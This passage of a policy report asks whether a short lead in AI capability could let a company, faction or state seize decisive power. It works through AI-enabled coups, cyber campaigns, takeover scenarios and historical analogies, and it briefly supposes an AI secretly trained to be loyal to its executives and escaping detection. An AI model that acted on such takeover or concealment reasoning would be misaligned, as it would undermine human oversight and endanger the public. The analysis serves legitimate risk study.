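The fourth premise is that followers will defend themselves with what they copy. Buterin (2025) gives the most detailed defence of it in *My response to AI 2027*, an essay against Kokotajlo's scenario. In the ending he criticises, an AI that controls most of the world kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argues that if the best AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-best can fit buildings with air filters, ultraviolet lamps and sensors. His essay concerns a hostile AI, but the reasoning applies equally to people who control one.

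Buterin estimates that cleaner air might cut disease transmission fourfold, immediately telling people that they are infected threefold, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He says that a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A tenfold cut would not stop measles in a population without immunity, where one infected person infects roughly 12 to 18 others. But Buterin's argument does not require perfect protection. He argues that an AI that already holds a strong position has good reason not to attack if the attack would probably fail even in part.

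He admits that a superior bug-finding tool would do a great deal of damage in the short run if only the attacker had it. Once such tools are openly available, he expects software developers to run them on their own code and fix the flaws before release. To protect people from AI persuasion, he wants them to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and only slightly less capable than the one trying to manipulate them. If that cannot reach everyone in time, he would start with politicians, civil servants and the staff of key companies.

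Buterin's argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities that the leader does not control must be in charge of physical security. The leader must be unable to disable every country's defences at once by hacking. And it must not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody sees a need for defence. He thinks governments could still fail the first condition by all relying on one contractor. Another participant in the discussion of Buterin's essay pointed out that if the only good defensive products come from the leader's own AI, the leader can make them badly or refuse to make them.

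Kokotajlo accepted much of this, including the warning against building a single dominant AI, but he doubted that the followers would be close enough. He wrote that a six-month lead is probably too large during a takeoff, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. At least one of them would also need an AI it could trust, and he expected the extra work of making it trustworthy to take more than three months. Tom Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, because a takeover would have to wait years for physical infrastructure. They disagree mainly about whether the leader has to build factories and robots before it can win. If it does, Davidson is right, but Kokotajlo's worry stands if hacking, persuasion or a political deal is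 enough.

Followers also have to make the effort to build defences. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps pace, nobody had already built one that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Copying a model makes a defence possible, but somebody still has to pay for it before the attack, when the danger is easy to doubt.

### Copies for attackers

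Followers may use a copied model to attack third parties instead. Abiri argues that leads are worth little because diffusion is fast, but he also regards fast diffusion as a danger. He expects that frontier models will be able to guide groups with modest resources through making a pathogen more dangerous, ordering its DNA and spreading it through the air. If so, every release that weakens the leader's monopoly on such knowledge would also increase the number of people who could misuse it.

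At least in cyber conflict, there is no general answer to whether defenders gain more than attackers from the same release. Lohn collected nine arguments that the field favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. For example, attackers need to succeed only once and can choose when to strike, while defenders decide how the network is built and can watch everything that happens on it. The balance will also differ between targets, since a large bank can pay people to watch its systems around the clock and a town's water utility often can't.

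Diffusion could remove one company's advantage but give the state a reason to gather new powers. Buterin notes that people who think about technologies that would let small groups cause mass destruction often see only one remedy, a dominant power that watches everyone. If copied models led to a series of serious attacks, a government could use the attacks to justify becoming that power. Buterin would instead make targets harder to damage, through cleaner air and safer code, so that nobody needs to watch everyone. Kokotajlo agrees in principle but thinks this will not always be possible, since societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by issuing body armour.

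### If every premise holds

A general lead of a few months would not let any company or country dominate all the others if the followers were close behind, acted together, had the hardware, and defended themselves before the leader could strike. A leader who understood this would have little reason to try. A decisive strategic advantage would be out of reach for as long as models kept spreading at their present speed. Buterin concludes that policies holding back open-weight models become riskier, because they remove the defenders' tools. He does not think this justifies speeding up frontier development, even if it is done openly, and he still favours slowing the approach to superintelligence.

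The conclusion applies to followers who can still resist once they have caught up. A foreign government can, because it has its own army and perhaps nuclear weapons that work whatever model its rival has. A parliament might not be able to. If its members get an equally good model after four months, but soldiers occupied the building in the third, the premises about copying and defence could be true of the world at large and still not protect them.

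## When can a lead be used before others catch up?

The occupied parliament loses because the leader's exploitation time is shorter than its exclusive period. Each of these has parts that can vary separately:

- Exclusive period = the follower's lag + the time the follower needs to field the capability or a defence − any head start that warning gives.
- Exploitation time = preparation that cannot begin before the capability exists + execution + consolidation.

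A lead can be decisive only if exploiting it takes less time than others need to catch up, and if the capability gap is large enough for the task. A plan that meets both conditions can still fail for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a conspirator revealing it. The literature supports individual parts of this comparison, but the comparison as a whole is original to this report, as are the four worked cases, their numbers and the later arithmetic on secrecy and repeated leads.

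### How long the exclusive period lasts

How long a leader can use its lead depends on how long followers will take to catch up, which may be longer than estimates of the current lead suggest. In one example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, a follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead.

Followers who obtain an equal model still have to put it to work, like the hospital network that needs a year to build one into its security. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives two reasons why adoption might be faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and very capable systems might remove the obstacles to their own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weak evidence about defence, because signing up for a chatbot takes a few minutes and changing a water utility's control software takes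 much longer. If AI did remove the obstacles, it would presumably remove some of the leader's as well.

An exclusive period can also end without anyone copying the capability. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of spread, as a complement to slowing the spread. Such measures can begin early if somebody foresees the capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a frontier model and its widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer". She suggests using it for measures such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. As an example of a warning, she cites OpenAI's report that its models were close to helping novices create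 known biological threats.

How much a warning helps depends on what the defence requires. If defenders need the new capability itself, a warning lets them arrange staff and contracts in advance, but they remain exposed until they get the model. If they need only air filters or a DNA-screening rule, they could have these in place before the capability exists, leaving no exclusive period.

Toner wants the buffer to be long because she is concerned with terrorists and criminals who get a capability late. She would lengthen it by modestly delaying the spread of dangerous models and forecasting their abilities earlier. When the leader is the threat, delaying the spread gives it more time to act, but an early forecast still helps people defend themselves.

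### What the leader has to fit in

Preparation counts towards the exploitation time only if the leader could not have done it earlier. Searching for software flaws that only the new model can find counts, but recruiting accomplices usually does not, because it can be done without a new model. Execution is the operation itself. Consolidation lasts until the followers can no longer reverse the result by catching up. Abiri accuses advocates of an AI arms race of taking this step for granted.

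Physical work tends to slow all of this down. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because running experiments, sourcing specialised materials and complying with regulation all take time. It also argues that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

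Having enough time doesn't help the leader if its system is only slightly better than its competitors'. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. Advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent people in every cognitive skill) seem to assume that at some level the leader dominates everyone one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader might instead need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. If AI advances one level a month, the leader would need to be fifteen months ahead. At one level a week, it would need a lead of less than four months.

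How much a gap matters also depends on who has the advantage. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models decisions about releasing open weights, with outcomes that depend partly on how effectively each actor turns a capability into harm or protection. Five people who already have passwords to a network may do far more with a small advantage than a ministry with an equally capable model and no plan for using it.

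### Four plans and three lags

The four plans considered here each rely on having better AI than the opponents. We assume that the gap is large enough for each plan, that followers get no warning, and that followers can field the capability or a defence on the day they catch up. The leader's exclusive period is then as long as the lag.

In the first plan, plotters already have allies in the army and the ministries, and need the new model only to cut the government's communications. They spend three days on the takeover and a week getting officials to accept it. The second plan ends with the same ten days, but the plotters first need 18 months to place new AI systems in the army and police. The third is a cyber campaign against another state. It takes two weeks to find flaws, five weeks to carry out intrusions, and three weeks to install hidden access that still works after the victims fix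 the flaws. In the fourth, a state spends two years manufacturing a new weapon and a month using it.

| Plan | Exploitation time | Done in time with a 2-month lag? | 4-month lag? | 9-month lag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot with the groundwork laid | 10 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plot that must first place AI systems in the security forces | 18 months and 10 days | No | No | No |
| Cyber campaign | 10 weeks (2.3 months) | No | Yes | Yes |
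| New weapon | 25 months | No | No | No |

Only the answer for the cyber campaign depends on which estimate of the lag is right. The other three hold across nearly the whole range of published estimates. Followers would have to catch up in under ten days to stop the well-prepared plot that way, and the weapon would require a lag of more than two years.

Assuming that followers can respond on the day they catch up favours them, and relaxing that assumption changes some of the answers. If the lag is two months and the victims of the cyber campaign take another month to repair their systems, the exclusive period grows to three months, which is long enough for the campaign. If a warning lets the victims start repairs a month earlier, the period is again too short.

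The weapon case changes more if the follower also needs two years for manufacture. A four-month lag then gives the leader an exclusive period of 28 months. Manufacture takes 24 of those, so the leader would have the weapon to itself for four months and need only one to use it. But two years of factory building is hard to hide. If the follower prepared its sites and materials more than three months before it could copy the design, the leader would have too little time to use the weapon. A follower with a cheaper defence might end the leader's advantage much sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states afraid of falling behind might resort to sabotage or missile strikes. They also cite a view, drawn from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons. On that view, slow progress in robotics limits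 what a software lead can do in the short term.

Davidson, who disagreed with Kokotajlo about whether six months would be enough for a takeover, described a possible shortcut in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Superintelligent AI might set up automated factories and quickly produce advanced weapons that were never part of the official military. He was unsure whether this would work.

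A plot that relies on AI systems in the security forces could succeed even if a short lead isn't enough to bring it about. Davidson thought a leader with exclusive access to superior AI would most obviously use it for advice on getting loyal systems deployed, which would leave the slow work of deployment still to do. But he also thought a head of state could manage without superior AI, by insisting that military AI should simply obey the commander-in-chief and using political power to overcome objections. Opponents with equally good models could not install them on drones that the government controls. In that case, the head of state's advantage comes from holding office, so it would remain after others caught up.

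### Where the comparison becomes less simple

Secrecy can lengthen a lead. Three months of private use before a release would turn a two-month public lag into a real lag of five months, which is long enough for the ten-week cyber campaign. Defenders who do not know about the model would also get no warning. Lawfare makes a related criticism of government reviews that focus on releases, noting that some of the most serious future risks might come from companies' internal deployments.

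Foreign intelligence services may still know about the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. A theft would shorten the lead over a foreign state but might not help a domestic regulator. Secrecy also makes some plans harder to carry out. Davidson noted that a company that secretly trained its AI to be loyal to its executives could be found out much later, if someone invented a better test and ran it on a stored copy of the weights. The company would therefore have to hold on to its power through years of improving tests.

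**Preparation on weaker models.** The exploitation time includes only work that has to wait for the new capability, so a determined planner will try to do as much as possible beforehand. If 15 of the 18 months spent placing AI in the security forces go to contracts, equipment and training that existing models can support, the exploitation time is three months and ten days. That fits inside a four-month lag but not a two-month one. Replacing the old model could in principle be as simple as a software update.

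The practical difficulty may be greater. Davidson expects armed forces to use hundreds of specialised AI systems that interact in complicated ways, so an outside company could not count on controlling them all through one model. This is less of a problem for a government because it owns the equipment. Davidson thinks the rulers of countries such as China and Russia have already completed at least half the steps towards this kind of coup. A short lead probably helps most whoever has prepared for it longest, which will often be a government already in power.

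A leader that keeps producing new capabilities can stay ahead even though each one spreads quickly. If a company makes an important advance every three months and followers need four months to match each one, it always has something that nobody else has. Six advances would keep it ahead for 19 months, long enough for the plot that takes 18 months and ten days.

Staying a few months ahead by repeatedly getting better models works only if being ahead in general is enough. Suppose plotters hide code in police systems in January, and the police can detect it with the models they get in May. The plotters' newer model won't help unless they have used it to replace or conceal the old code. They have to keep protecting their earlier work, and each update is another chance to be caught. If different companies take turns in the lead, none of them has a continuous lead.

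*Demonstrating Restraint* raises the possibility that a small lead in AI development could compound into a much larger one. Amadori and colleagues quote a prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Public models have not shown this so far, though unreleased ones could be further apart.

**A leader has to guess how long it has before rivals catch up.** It sees what they have released but may not know what they are using internally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI-driven technological revolution could cause pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken. A planner who thought lags of two, four and nine months were equally likely would give the ten-week campaign a two-in-three chance of finishing in time. Even that could be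 too optimistic because, as Toner points out, someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking.

Cautious people will not start a coup or an attack with uncertain odds if failure would mean prison or war. But uncertainty can make a leader more likely to act if they believe their advantage is about to disappear, because waiting for better information uses up the time they have left.

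## Have short technological leads decided contests before?

States have held technological leads over one another for centuries, and Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, drew on that history to argue that a lead of months could be enough. He was answering people who accepted Christiano's forecast of gradual progress and concluded that nobody could get far enough ahead to dominate. Kokotajlo summarized that forecast as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Even if progress were that gradual, he saw a chance of 30% or more that a single AI project, or a single AI, could dominate.

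### Thirty years, divided by the speed-up

Kokotajlo compared the military strength of states in different decades. He used the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. His examples include warships and aircraft, which new designs made obsolete every decade or two.

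If technology moves ten times as fast, 30 years of progress takes three years. At a hundred times the speed, it takes less than four months. Kokotajlo inferred that a lead in that range could then bring the dominance that once required a 30-year lead.

He also had to show that somebody could get such a lead. In his model, each project can use its own secret discoveries and everyone's public ones, so the project with the most secret discoveries keeps pulling away from the runner-up without having to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He expected spies and leaks to be only slightly more effective than today, since people and their institutions would not speed up a hundredfold. Investors or a government could fund the project while it kept its best work off the market.

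The value of a short lead depends heavily on how much AI speeds up technological progress. Kokotajlo equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would be worth 30 years only if technology advanced at least 60 times as fast, and a four-month lead only if it advanced at least 90 times as fast.

The 30-year figure is also shaky. The Taliban fought the United States largely with weapons left over from the Soviet war of the 1980s, yet they returned to power in 2021. And the figure describes whole countries, not companies. An airline or a chemical company sent back from 1939 to 1910 would have known much that nobody else did, but it would have had no army or steel industry to put that knowledge to use. An AI company today may be in a similar position.

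### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later reviewed his own post and recommended against including it in a collection of the year's best writing. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

Suppose a field produces ten useful ideas a year, and dominating it takes a 30-year lead. A leader hoarding 30 ideas is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the lead needed for dominance falls to three years, but followers can find those 30 ideas in less than four months. The leader still has a tenth of the lead it needs.

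Kokotajlo explained the exception with two cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the gap stays at three seconds. Similarly, if every project relies entirely on its own secret ideas, the leader stays three years ahead while those years become more valuable. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

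He gave up the argument but not all of its conclusion. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to three years would probably be enough during a fast enough period, and that leads of this length are common in technology. He thought a company that did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still reach a decisive position. He also imagined a company capturing the American government through lobbying, activism and some underhanded tactics, without having to fight it. But he admitted he was confused, because his corrected model made sudden takeovers look unlikely, while he believed many had happened in history.

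### How long past races lasted

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared six strategic technology races of the twentieth century in chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence*. He put the gap between the first country and the second at roughly 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, four for satellites, one for putting a person into space, four for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. Katja Grace sums up the range as a few months to a few years in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her notes for an online reading group on the book.

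Half of these lags are as short as the AI lags of 2026, and none of the six gave the leader dominance over its main rival. The Soviet Union's four-month lead in reaching orbit brought it prestige but very little it could use against anyone. Bostrom attributes some of the catching up to espionage and published information. Followers also learn from a successful demonstration that the technology is possible, and fear of falling behind makes them hurry.

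His closest parallel to AI is a pair of mathematical discoveries that needed no new factories. Academics published the two basic methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known both methods since the early 1970s and kept them secret. Their lead of several years did not noticeably change Britain's standing in the world.

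### Gas and battleships

Germany tried to use its lead in poison gas on 22 April 1915, when its troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres. The French colonial troops and reservists opposite choked or fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line. The Germans advanced about three kilometres and dug in for the night. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German commander, had approved the attack as a trial and a distraction from an offensive he was preparing in the east, so he had provided no large reserve to send through the gap.

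British forces replied with chlorine at Loos on 25 September, five months later. Germany's advantage shrank much sooner, because Allied soldiers were breathing through chemically treated cloth within days. A deserter had described the cylinders to the French about a week before the attack, but Allied commanders did almost nothing in response. Germany needed fresh divisions behind the front that evening to exploit the surprise, and five months as the only side using chlorine could not make up for their absence. The historian L. F. Haber, whose father Fritz had directed the German gas effort, concluded in *The Poisonous Cloud* (1986) that gas was a failure as a weapon for the rest of the war too.

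Britain's battleship HMS *Dreadnought* had a much longer lead. She entered service in December 1906, with ten heavy guns and a speed that no existing battleship could match. Germany's first equivalent, *Nassau*, followed 34 months later, in October 1909. But one ship could not control the sea, and Britain did not have a second battleship of this type until early 1909. By the time *Nassau* entered service, the Royal Navy had four, along with three fast battlecruisers.

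Admiral Jacky Fisher, who had pushed the design through, wanted to use Britain's naval superiority before Germany could catch up. He suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should seize or sink the German fleet in harbour, as Britain had done to the Danes at Copenhagen in 1807. By Fisher's account, the King told him he must be mad. Britain still had more of the new battleships in August 1914, about 20 to Germany's 13, but that margin came from its shipyards and spending. Kokotajlo's claim that one modern ship could defeat an entire older fleet is also too strong, since Germany still chose to take six older battleships to the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

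### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949. The 49-month American monopoly is the standard example of a decisive advantage that its holder did not use. Historians have given two explanations, which apply to different years.

Until about 1948, the United States had too few atomic bombs to exploit its monopoly. The historian David Rosenberg found that the stockpile contained nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Aircraft able to carry them were also scarce, and assembling a bomb took a trained team days. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and kill 2.7 million people, but would not by itself force a surrender. Readers of Katja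 Grace's notes disagreed about whether an early attack would have worked. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking early and quickly replacing its bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

The United States kept its nuclear advantage for several years after the first Soviet test, because the Soviet Union still lacked a reliable way to strike American cities. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg in dating this window from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, so a shortage of bombs no longer explains why it didn't attack. Senior officers and the mathematician John von Neumann argued for a preventive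 war. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, von Neumann expected war to become inevitable once the Soviet Union had an arsenal. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower objected that there "just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

The restraint of those years is better evidence about the American government of the time than about nuclear weapons. A ruler who cared less about casualties might have decided differently. Katja Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group within the country could hardly have done so. This matters for AI because a faction could hold the lead.

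American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later. The United States had tried hard to keep its secrets, but Soviet spies had dramatic successes in both the American and British wartime bomb programmes (Ord 2022). David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, judged that without this intelligence the Soviet Union would not have had a bomb until 1951 or 1952.

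### Codebreaking and conquest

Britain used its lead in codebreaking for most of the Second World War. Polish mathematicians had broken Enigma, the German military cipher machine, in 1932, and they shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. From May 1940, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park read the German air force's main cipher almost without interruption. They began reading naval messages regularly in 1941, lost access to the U-boats' messages in February 1942 when Germany added a fourth wheel to the machine, and regained it that December.

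Germany could have ended this advantage within weeks by changing its machines or procedures, so the lead lasted only as long as German commanders trusted Enigma. The Allies worked hard to protect that trust, for example by sending a reconnaissance plane to "find" a convoy whose position they already knew, so that the enemy would blame the plane. German investigators repeatedly examined the navy's losses and concluded that the cipher was safe. The Allies could also exploit each decrypt within hours or days, because they already had the ships and aircraft to act on it.

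Good information could not make up for a lack of forces. British commanders on Crete knew the plan for the German airborne invasion of May 1941 and still lost the island. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran who became the official historian of British intelligence, thought the codebreakers had shortened the war by at least two years. His estimate is hard to verify, and the United States would have had an atomic bomb in August 1945 either way, but few historians doubt that codebreaking gave the Allies a large advantage.

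The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru were the most complete takeovers of the five cases. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in November 1532 with 168 men and entered the Inca capital, Cuzco, a year later. Kokotajlo argues from these conquests, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that a small group can take over without being stronger than everyone else combined. Christiano had assumed otherwise in a guest section of Katja Grace's notes, where he calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world.

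In Kokotajlo's account, a conqueror persuades people to obey him one group at a time. He wins a battle, gains allies, and takes them into the next one. Kokotajlo estimated that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Technology helped the Spaniards but did not make them invincible, and they came close to annihilation several times. Many swapped their steel armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

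Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) describes native states that sought out the Spaniards to use against local enemies. The Tlaxcalans, who had long fought the Aztecs, supplied many of the troops who besieged the Aztec capital. Smallpox had killed much of the city's population and its new emperor before the siege began. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war that had followed an epidemic. How much disease mattered is still disputed. Kokotajlo thinks it weakened the empires but doesn't explain who took them over. He points to the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period without help from disease. The sources are also biased toward the winners. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the people who were defeated.

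The Spaniards took the capitals quickly but were slow to consolidate control. They governed through local rulers for years, and an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572. By then the Incas had learned to use captured horses and weapons, but they couldn't produce steel or breed enough horses to catch up.

### Why some leaders could use their lead

| Case | Lead | Time needed to exploit it | Readiness | Outcome |
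|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine at Ypres | 5 months, but only days before crude masks | Hours to days | No reserves for a breakthrough | Three kilometres on the first day |
| HMS *Dreadnought* | 34 months | Years, to build a fleet | One ship until early 1909 | A naval arms race |
| American atomic bomb | 49 months, plus several years before the Soviet Union could reliably strike back | Years, to build up a stockpile | 50 bombs in mid-1948 | No attack on the Soviet Union |
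| Bletchley Park | Several years, with a ten-month gap for U-boat messages | Hours to days per message | Forces and cover stories in place | Major help to the Allied victory |
| Mexico and Peru | Much longer than the campaigns | One to two years to take each capital | Horses, steel and a growing number of allies | Both empires overthrown |

These outcomes depended on preparation as well as the length of the lead. Britain led with *Dreadnought* for almost three years and ended up in an arms race, while the Allies could use a decrypted message to sink a vessel within days. The leaders who succeeded already had most of what they needed when they gained the advantage, or could get it from allies as they went. An AI lead would therefore help well-prepared plotters more than a state that still has to build its new weapon.

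Unlike Germany's gas troops, the codebreakers could hide their advantage. Soldiers attacked with chlorine could tell what had happened and how to respond, whereas decrypting a message leaves no trace on the enemy's side. Zero-day exploits are somewhere in between, since victims may not notice an attack for a long time but can close the flaw when they do. Using AI to disguise a company's conduct might be more like the codebreaking at Bletchley Park, and using it to shut down a power grid more like the gas attack at Ypres.

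Whether people with a lead will use it is harder to judge from so few cases. The British king and American presidents refused to strike first, although Fisher and some American officers were willing. Cortés and Pizarro faced no comparable check because Spain was months away by sea, and both stood to become rich. If a few people who answer to nobody hold an AI lead, the restraint of the 1940s and 1950s is poor evidence of what they would do.

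### How far the comparison carries

Five famous cases cannot show how often short leads decide contests, because people remember dramatic successes better than failures. Kokotajlo chose Cortés and Pizarro because they were extreme examples, predicted that there would be others, and found Afonso after 20 minutes of searching. When asked about failed conquistadors, he mentioned perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and he did not know how many attempts on India had failed. Only the gas attack involved a lead of a few months between rivals of similar strength, and it was badly prepared, so these cases don't show what a well-prepared rival could have done in the same time.

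None of the earlier technologies could speed up its own development in the way AI might. Chlorine did not help chemists invent a better gas, and owning a battleship did not make the next one easier to design. The closest parallel is at Bletchley Park, where one day's decrypts often supplied the likely phrases that codebreakers needed to work out the next day's settings, so each success made the next one easier. This advantage was fragile. A single change to the Enigma machine stopped the codebreakers from reading U-boat messages for ten months, even though the Germans who made the change did not know that anyone was reading them.

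## What do zero-day exploits show about short-lived advantages?

A software flaw that only an attacker knows about gives an advantage much like the one Bletchley Park gained by breaking Enigma. The advantage lasts while the victim suspects nothing, and the victim may end it by accident. Such flaws are far more common than broken ciphers, and researchers have data on hundreds of them. That makes them better evidence than a handful of wars for how long a secret advantage lasts and what its holder does when likely to lose it.

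### From discovery to patch

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Someone who finds one can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and then use it secretly, store it or sell it. They can also report the flaw to the maker. Some makers pay for reports, but *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes a grey market in which the most valuable exploits reportedly sold for over $100,000 and the American government was the biggest buyer.

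The flaw stops being secret when the maker learns of it, perhaps because a victim investigates an intrusion or another researcher finds the same mistake. The maker then releases a patch, which also alerts attackers who did not know about the flaw, and they can exploit it until users install the patch. Many organisations test a patch first in case it breaks something else. Axelrod and Iliev cite a 2012 study in which about 30% of published flaws were still unpatched after a month. RAND, an American research organisation, found that minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones but only every 178 days for industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as power plants.

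The holder of a zero-day has lost exclusive knowledge of the flaw by the time the patch is out, but each target stays exposed until it installs the patch. Someone who updates a phone tonight is protected from the exploit months before a factory that has to wait for its next maintenance shutdown.

### How long the secret lasts

The best-known estimate comes from another RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which analysed data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of them still unknown to the public. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit and its flaw survive for 6.9 years on average after the initial discovery. About a quarter last no more than a year and a half, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. They found no characteristic of a flaw, such as its type or the software it affected, that predicted whether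 it would last.

Within a year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile of zero-days. Once somebody had found a usable flaw, building a working exploit took a median of 22 days. The holder of a typical zero-day thus had years to use an exploit that took weeks to build.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article on how American agencies decide which flaws to report, notes that the dataset behind these figures is small and perhaps untypical, and that it covers flaws becoming public. Such data would not show a hostile intelligence service finding the same flaw and keeping quiet, which worries critics of stockpiling more and matters for conflicts between states. The long lifetimes are also disputed by Brown, of the exploit company Exodus, who put the average closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years, in Motherboard's *Zero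 Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. He saw less of the market than Ablon and Bogart, but his experience was more recent than much of their data. The 6.9-year figure is now mainly of historical interest, since the data behind it end in 2016.

Google's security teams publish newer figures for a different interval, from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which presents the yearly report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, estimates that the average was minus seven days in 2025. The average is negative because many attacks begin before the patch exists. It was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Breaker Rolfe (2024), in *Google Mandiant*, reported that it fell from 32 days to five in between.

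Google's averages don't contradict RAND's, because Google's cover only flaws that attackers used and investigators noticed. They leave out an exploit that an intelligence service keeps in reserve for eight years. The number of zero-days known to have been used in attacks has stayed fairly steady. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023.

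Disclosure often brings in more attackers. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups were exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft released patches in late July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. The security company Flashpoint found that, by its own measure, the time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025. Flaws that were already public when attackers used them make up more than 80% of Flashpoint's list of exploited flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*.

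Even a prompt patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so a flaw that stays secret for only a few weeks can give a spy more than a year of access. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 122 days before victims of espionage noticed the intruders. With one especially stealthy backdoor, the average was 393 days. Kutscher adds that this backdoor routinely survived the victims' clean-up, and that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days and so cannot work out how the intruder got in.

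### Use it now or save it?

Anyone with a secret exploit has to decide whether to use it today and risk exposing it, or to save it for a more important occasion. Axelrod and Iliev built a mathematical model of this choice. Time passes in periods of, say, a year, and five quantities matter:

- s, the stakes: what the holder would gain by using the tool in the present period. The holder knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones.
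- S, stealth: the probability that the tool still works next period if the holder uses it now.
- P, persistence: the probability that the tool still works next period if the holder leaves it unused.
- w, the discount factor: what a gain next year is worth today. Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9.
- V, the value of the tool: the total gain its holder can expect from it over time.

Using the tool now brings the stakes plus a chance of having the tool again next year, which is worth s + wSV. Waiting brings only the chance of having it next year, wPV. The holder should use the tool if s + wSV is greater than wPV, or

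s > w(P − S)V.

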